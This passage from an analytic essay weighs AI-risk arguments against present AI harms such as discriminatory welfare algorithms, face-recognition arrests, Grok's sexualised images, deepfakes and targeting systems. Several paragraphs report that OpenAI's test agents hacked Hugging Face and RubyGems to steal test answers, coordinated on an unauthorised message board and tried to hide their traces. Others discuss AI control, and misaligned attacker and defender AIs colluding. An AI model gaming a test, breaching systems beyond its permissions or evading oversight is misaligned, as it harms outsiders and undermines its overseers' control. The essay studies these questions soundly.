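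Heidi Khlaaf, an AI expert whose Channel 4 interview Bender and her colleagues recommend, makes a narrower objection. She says the concern about Mythos, an Anthropic model, lies in the company's "purposely vague language". Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic had gathered technology companies to use Mythos to strengthen their critical software. Khlaaf's complaint would be fair even if Mythos were as capable as Anthropic says, because outsiders need details to judge how large the danger is and which defences to improve. The same complaint applied to OpenAI. When Hugging Face published a 23-page report on the breach in late July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own account, as Fortune (2026) noted. But it did bring in METR and the research group Redwood Research to examine how the models had behaved. Such outside investigation is the best remedy for vague claims, whether they exaggerate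 a model's power or play it down.

The incident also started a debate on the left. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) urged readers of The Nation to be afraid and regulate aggressively.

### What Kapoor and Narayanan changed their minds about

In their essay of 14 September, Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between AI safety researchers, who have largely seen the incidents as cases of misalignment, and security practitioners, who have largely seen them as failures to take basic precautions. They call the incidents "primarily a security story" and say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. They want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do.

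But they don't think old security methods will be enough for more capable agents. They call for more investment in AI control, which means restricting and monitoring agents so that they cannot do serious damage even if they misbehave. They expect an extra dollar to achieve more in control than in alignment. They also call cyberoffense an urgent risk, because agents can carry it out autonomously, whereas a biological attacker still needs materials and equipment.

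Kapoor and Narayanan admit three errors in the essay. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing a model, as opposed to deploying it widely. They also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are across fields, which led them to underestimate how quickly it could improve at cybersecurity.

The error about testing undermines a central part of their framework. In 2025 they argued that risks arise mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to those risks. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not serving any customer, which shows that a company can harm outsiders with a dangerous model it never releases.

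Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to fears of misalignment had also relied on their confidence in companies. Their 2025 essay imagines a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it tried to steal them, they argued, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. The Hugging Face breach closely resembles this example. OpenAI told its models to solve a test, they stole the answers from a real company, and OpenAI deactivated the unreleased one. Trying a system out on small jobs first protects the public only if the system cannot reach anything important during the trial.

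Kapoor and Narayanan think much of their framework has held up, including what they call the continuity hypothesis. They say the incidents support this hypothesis because the behaviour of "rogue" agents became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. They add that the public reaction was fierce even though the harm was small, and credit the AI safety community with keeping pressure on companies.

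The modest damage gives critics little reason to call the danger small. OpenAI's models were trying to get the answers to a test, and someone with the same access who wanted to cause harm could have done much more. Hobbhahn thinks OpenAI was lucky that the breach hit another AI company and not ordinary people. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), Dean Ball, an OpenAI vice-president, warned that malicious actors will deliberately deploy swarms of agents, with advantages that these agents lacked. The critics' opponents can cite the breach as evidence of capability, but it doesn't show how much harm a deliberate attack would do.

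The discovered cases are also a flawed basis for judging how well agents can hide, since agents that hid well would not be among them. Some of the warnings also came late. OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software repository, before they broke into Hugging Face, but Reuters did not report the RubyGems attack until 11 September, nearly two months after Hugging Face's announcement.

Early warnings are useful if people act on them. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that society should treat accidents that do little damage as a chance to prepare, as it did with the Morris worm, which prompted the creation of a national computer emergency response team. The team's official announcement came five weeks later, but it started with four part-time workers, and building a wider network of such teams took until about 2005. The foundation warns that there won't be nearly as much time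 with AI.

### If progress is too fast for the defences

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that there will be enough time. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and soon far exceeds human abilities. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, predicts that such a loop of self-improvement will begin within two to ten years. It accepts that control is valuable in the early stages and might work indefinitely if AI stayed near its present level, but argues that the comparison with phishing filters does not hold for a much more capable system.

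It borrows an illustration from the computer scientist James Mickens. A good password and caution about strange emails will protect most people from ordinary criminals, but not from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Organisations that face such an adversary need more than computer security, and an intelligence agency, for example, also has to make sure its own employees are not spies. The group concludes that the safest course with a superhuman AI is to make sure it never becomes an enemy, which puts alignment ahead of control. It adds that defenders cannot simply set their own AI against the attacker's, because if both are misaligned they might make a deal with each other.

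Narayanan and Kapoor had partly answered this in 2025, arguing that better AI also helps people detect deception, and that defenders can examine a system's internals and put several layers of defence around it. In September 2026 they said they were cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capabilities, given the right investments and policies. This claim is weaker than the 2025 essay's because it depends on companies taking precautions that OpenAI did not take in July.

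The Hugging Face breach does not show which of them is right. The agents were far less capable than Mossad, since Hugging Face noticed them within days and used an open-weight model to retrace their steps. Their unauthorised message board makes cooperation between AI systems less hypothetical, but these agents shared a task, so it is little evidence of whether an attacking and a defending system would collude. Investigating an attack with another developer's model, as Hugging Face did, seems a sensible precaution if collusion is a concern.

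The disagreement is mainly about how quickly attackers will improve. Email filters and the people trying to get past them improved together over decades. If attackers' abilities improve sharply within months, a hospital that takes a year to update its systems will be exposed however good the available defences are. The events the AI Futures Project forecasts would make that problem much worse, but the forecast is no reason to neglect the hospital's defences, because the group itself says such measures can gain time in the early stages.

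## Harms that have already happened: discrimination, surveillance, deepfakes and misinformation

The ethics critics can make their case without forecasts because the incidents they want officials to act on have already happened. The five cases below vary widely in how much of the harm came from the software and how much from the people using it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim part of the cost of childcare from the tax authority. From 2013, its benefits office used a self-learning algorithm with dozens of indicators to pick out applications likely to contain errors, which staff then checked. From March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Non-citizens who also matched other indicators were more likely to be checked manually. These details come from *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), in which the Dutch privacy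 regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two other unlawful uses of nationality data.

Officials ruined families after the check by treating small paperwork mistakes as fraud and demanding large repayments. The country's highest administrative court approved this "all-or-nothing" approach for years although it knew the consequences, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), a parliamentary committee report, blamed the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts. It also found that risk-based selection had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment, and that officials had made matters worse by sharing unsubstantiated risk scores.

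Estimates of the number of victims vary. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, estimates that 26,000 people were wrongly treated as deliberate frauds. The government has compensated 44,000 people, but sources told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them were not victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The finance ministry did not explicitly deny this. If the sources are right, at most 24,000 of those compensated were victims, which is close to Bouwmeester's estimate.

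The scandal brought down Mark Rutte's third cabinet in January 2021 (DutchNews, 2023). The courts are still assigning liability. A ruling published on 25 November 2026 held the State liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, and Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about it in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026). Redress is slow, with one foundation settling about 300 claims a month when it needs to reach 675 for the government to meet its target of the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026).

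The tax authority dropped the nationality indicator in 2018. In 2025, the regulator expressed serious doubts about whether many of the tax authority's other algorithms were lawful, according to Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025). The tax authority has since submitted a plan for testing them.

The algorithm made foreigners more likely to be checked, so it contributed to the discrimination. But the law and the officials determined what happened to a parent with a missing document. Picking families at random would have spread the suffering more evenly without reducing it much.

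### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home for stealing watches from a shop, a crime he had nothing to do with. Investigators had run a still from the shop's security video through face-recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Williams as a possible match. A detective put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

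By January 2025 the Washington Post had identified eight people in the United States, most of them Black, whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. The true number is probably higher, because police often do not disclose that they used the software. The newspaper also found that 15 police departments had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

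Police could have cleared most of these people with ordinary detective work, such as checking an alibi. But the software contributed more here than in the Dutch case, because without the search nothing would have connected Williams to the shop. It also weakened the witness identification that was supposed to catch its mistakes. A program that searches millions of photographs for the closest resemblance tends to find someone who looks like the thief, so a witness who then picks that person out adds little evidence. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many algorithms wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

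Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000. The settlement, which binds only Detroit, also bars its police from arresting anyone based solely on a facial recognition match or on a line-up held directly after one, and requires the city to audit its facial recognition cases back to 2017.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the woman's own picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not examine the users' requests, so its figure includes images of invented people and is not a count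 of victims.

Elon Musk, who owns X, said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations in January. The British government also brought into force a law, passed by Parliament the year before, that made it an offence to create intimate images of someone without their consent. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued his AI company over images of her. X first limited image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

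Users wanted these images, and people made similar ones before Grok existed, but Grok required no skill and supplied an audience. Much of the scale of the harm therefore came from the product and the company's choice to release it without adequate limits. The harm was also easier to stop than harm from the open image models that Kapoor and colleagues worried about in 2024, because Grok runs on the company's own servers.

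### Election misinformation

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden urged them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the call. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and a telephone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. The commission also ruled that an existing law on automated calls covers voices made with AI. A jury acquitted Kramer of state charges in 2025. Biden won the primary, and nobody has shown that the call stopped a significant number of people from voting.

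The critics disagree about how much such fakes matter. Bender, Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots co-authors listed synthetic media among present harms in 2023. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), by Kapoor and Narayanan, reviewed cases that WIRED had collected from elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. One candidate who had lost his voice, for example, used a clone of it to read out his own words. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. They concluded that the problem is people's demand for misinformation that fits their politics, which cheaper supply does little to change.

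That is a good application of the marginal-risk test, but it has two limits. The collection could only include fakes that somebody noticed, and a few hundred dollars per video adds up to millions for 10,000 videos. The review also predates most of the evidence on chatbots that argue with voters individually, which is a different danger.

Two experiments from 2026 measured that danger. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to secret manipulation in an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came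 up, without telling them that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

These results fit neither group of critics well. A system that beats debate champions is hard to describe as merely faulty, and Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of what an actor costs does not apply to a machine that can hold a million conversations. But the large effect came from a conversation openly meant to persuade, and a campaign still has to get people to sit through such a conversation. An AI can also change minds with true statements, which is not misinformation. So far there is less evidence that AI has done serious harm through election misinformation than through discrimination, wrongful arrests or sexual deepfakes.

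### Autonomous weapons

Gebru's leading example in 2026 has been autonomous weapons, and other writers on the left use it in the same way. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, introduces the subject by noting that AI is already killing people, because armies use it to direct weapons with minimal human oversight.

Armies publish little about their use of AI, so the record is thinner than for the other cases. In the best-known account, published in April 2024, the magazine +972 drew on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers to report that Lavender, a system that helps people choose targets, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten.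 The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers were right, the software generated targets faster than any human staff could, while commanders decided how little checking to require and how many civilian deaths to accept.

Sparrow argued in a 2007 paper, *Killer Robots*, that nobody could fairly answer for the deaths caused by a fully autonomous weapon, since neither its programmers nor its commander would control its choices. He saw this as a reason not to use one. Gebru, by contrast, asks who built the bridge because she thinks there is always somebody to hold responsible. Both want people to remain answerable for the killing, but the 20-second approvals show how easily an army can keep a person in the process without that person exercising much judgement.

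Others besides the ethics critics have raised this example. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, which later wrote the pause letter, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and Musk signed it.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. Bender had made a similar point to the BBC in May, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

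Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide the best test of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In the first half of 2024, they ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

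The headlines about extinction raised people's estimates of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe regardless of which headlines they had read. The one hint of distraction came in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051), and the larger third study did not reproduce it.

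*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in concluding from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself, quoted by the University of Zurich, says only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of attention to present ones. Her participants read five headlines, which is very different from years of news coverage. They could also rate every danger as serious without having to choose between them, whereas legislatures have limited time, research funders have limited money and newspapers have limited front-page space.

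Bender worries about those institutions. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, she feared that the money flowing into AI would help turn officials' attention to hypothetical future dangers, according to KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026). A survey of the public cannot test this, so researchers would have to count bills, hearings, grants and articles over several years and separate distraction from the general growth of interest in AI.

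Individual examples give mixed evidence on whether extinction warnings displace concern about present harms. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That is the kind of displacement the critics describe, although the government cited crime and national security more than extinction. But the protests Lennard mentions grew in a year full of warnings about extinction. Such warnings may have too little effect on the public to displace other concerns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that extinction messages have not produced sustained mobilisation, while concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

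### Objections to putting present harms first

Even if talk of catastrophe does distract from present harms, that would not make a catastrophe less likely. The Dutch scandal shows that officials can do great harm with a fairly simple algorithm. This is compatible with any view of what more capable systems will do, and it is no evidence about whether a model can help someone make a virus.

Another objection, about scale, comes from the philosopher Huw Price, whose *Big bang, low bar* answers a 2023 Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A rare event that killed millions could therefore outweigh many wrongful arrests. Gebru's reply is about the burden of proof. She told Duran that when reporters ask how she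 knows that "magical machine gods" do not exist, she answers that she is not the person to ask. That is a fair answer to someone who offers no mechanism, but a poor one to a question about cyberattacks, for which the Hugging Face breach supplied a mechanism.

Phillips (2026), writing from the left, objects to the argument about motives in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, noting that the false alarms in the story of the boy who cried wolf did not mean there were no wolves. Phillips accepts that companies may gain from exaggeration, but says the evidence must still be examined. Many people who warn about AI have no shares to sell, including independent academics and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of risks to the banking system. The journalist Kelsey Piper and the AI researcher Alex Turner also argue that a fear can be justified even if companies profit from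 it.

The critics have two replies. Gebru told Duran that the coded message of the warnings is that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. This would explain why a company might advertise the dangers of its own product, but it doesn't explain Bailey. Lennard declines to guess what the executives believe and argues that their warnings are convenient whether or not they are sincere. Her reply is better because it still holds if they are sincere, and it is also compatible with everything Phillips says about wolves.

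### What the critics ask for

The ethics critics' main remedy is liability under existing laws, which Gebru, in Goodman's interview, accused companies of trying to avoid. The cases give this remedy some support. Williams won his settlement under civil-rights law, the Federal Communications Commission used a 1991 law against the cloned Biden voice, and the Dutch regulator relied on general data-protection law. But Williams waited more than four years, and the Dutch children's ruling came nearly six years after the cabinet fell. Existing law also had gaps, so British ministers needed a new offence to deal with the images from Grok.

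They also want transparency. Gebru calls her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" in an interview with Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*. She complains that developers neglect basic practices such as documenting their systems and keeping test questions out of the training data. She wants research funding that does not come from companies or the military. Openness would have helped in at least two of the cases, since a parent cannot contest a risk score, or a defendant a face-recognition match, without being told about it. It would also help people judge whether a new model is dangerous.

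Protection for workers is the remedy that these cases test least. In 2023 Bender, Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots co-authors complained of exploitative labour practices, which include the low pay and harsh conditions of people who label data and filter violent material for AI companies. Bender told KIRO 7 that policy debates should centre on those who experience the harms, such as people living near data centres and employees who lose their jobs "because their boss says a machine can do their job". An employer can dismiss people because of a sales pitch even if the machine does the job badly, so these workers need protection whether or not Bender is right about what AI can do.
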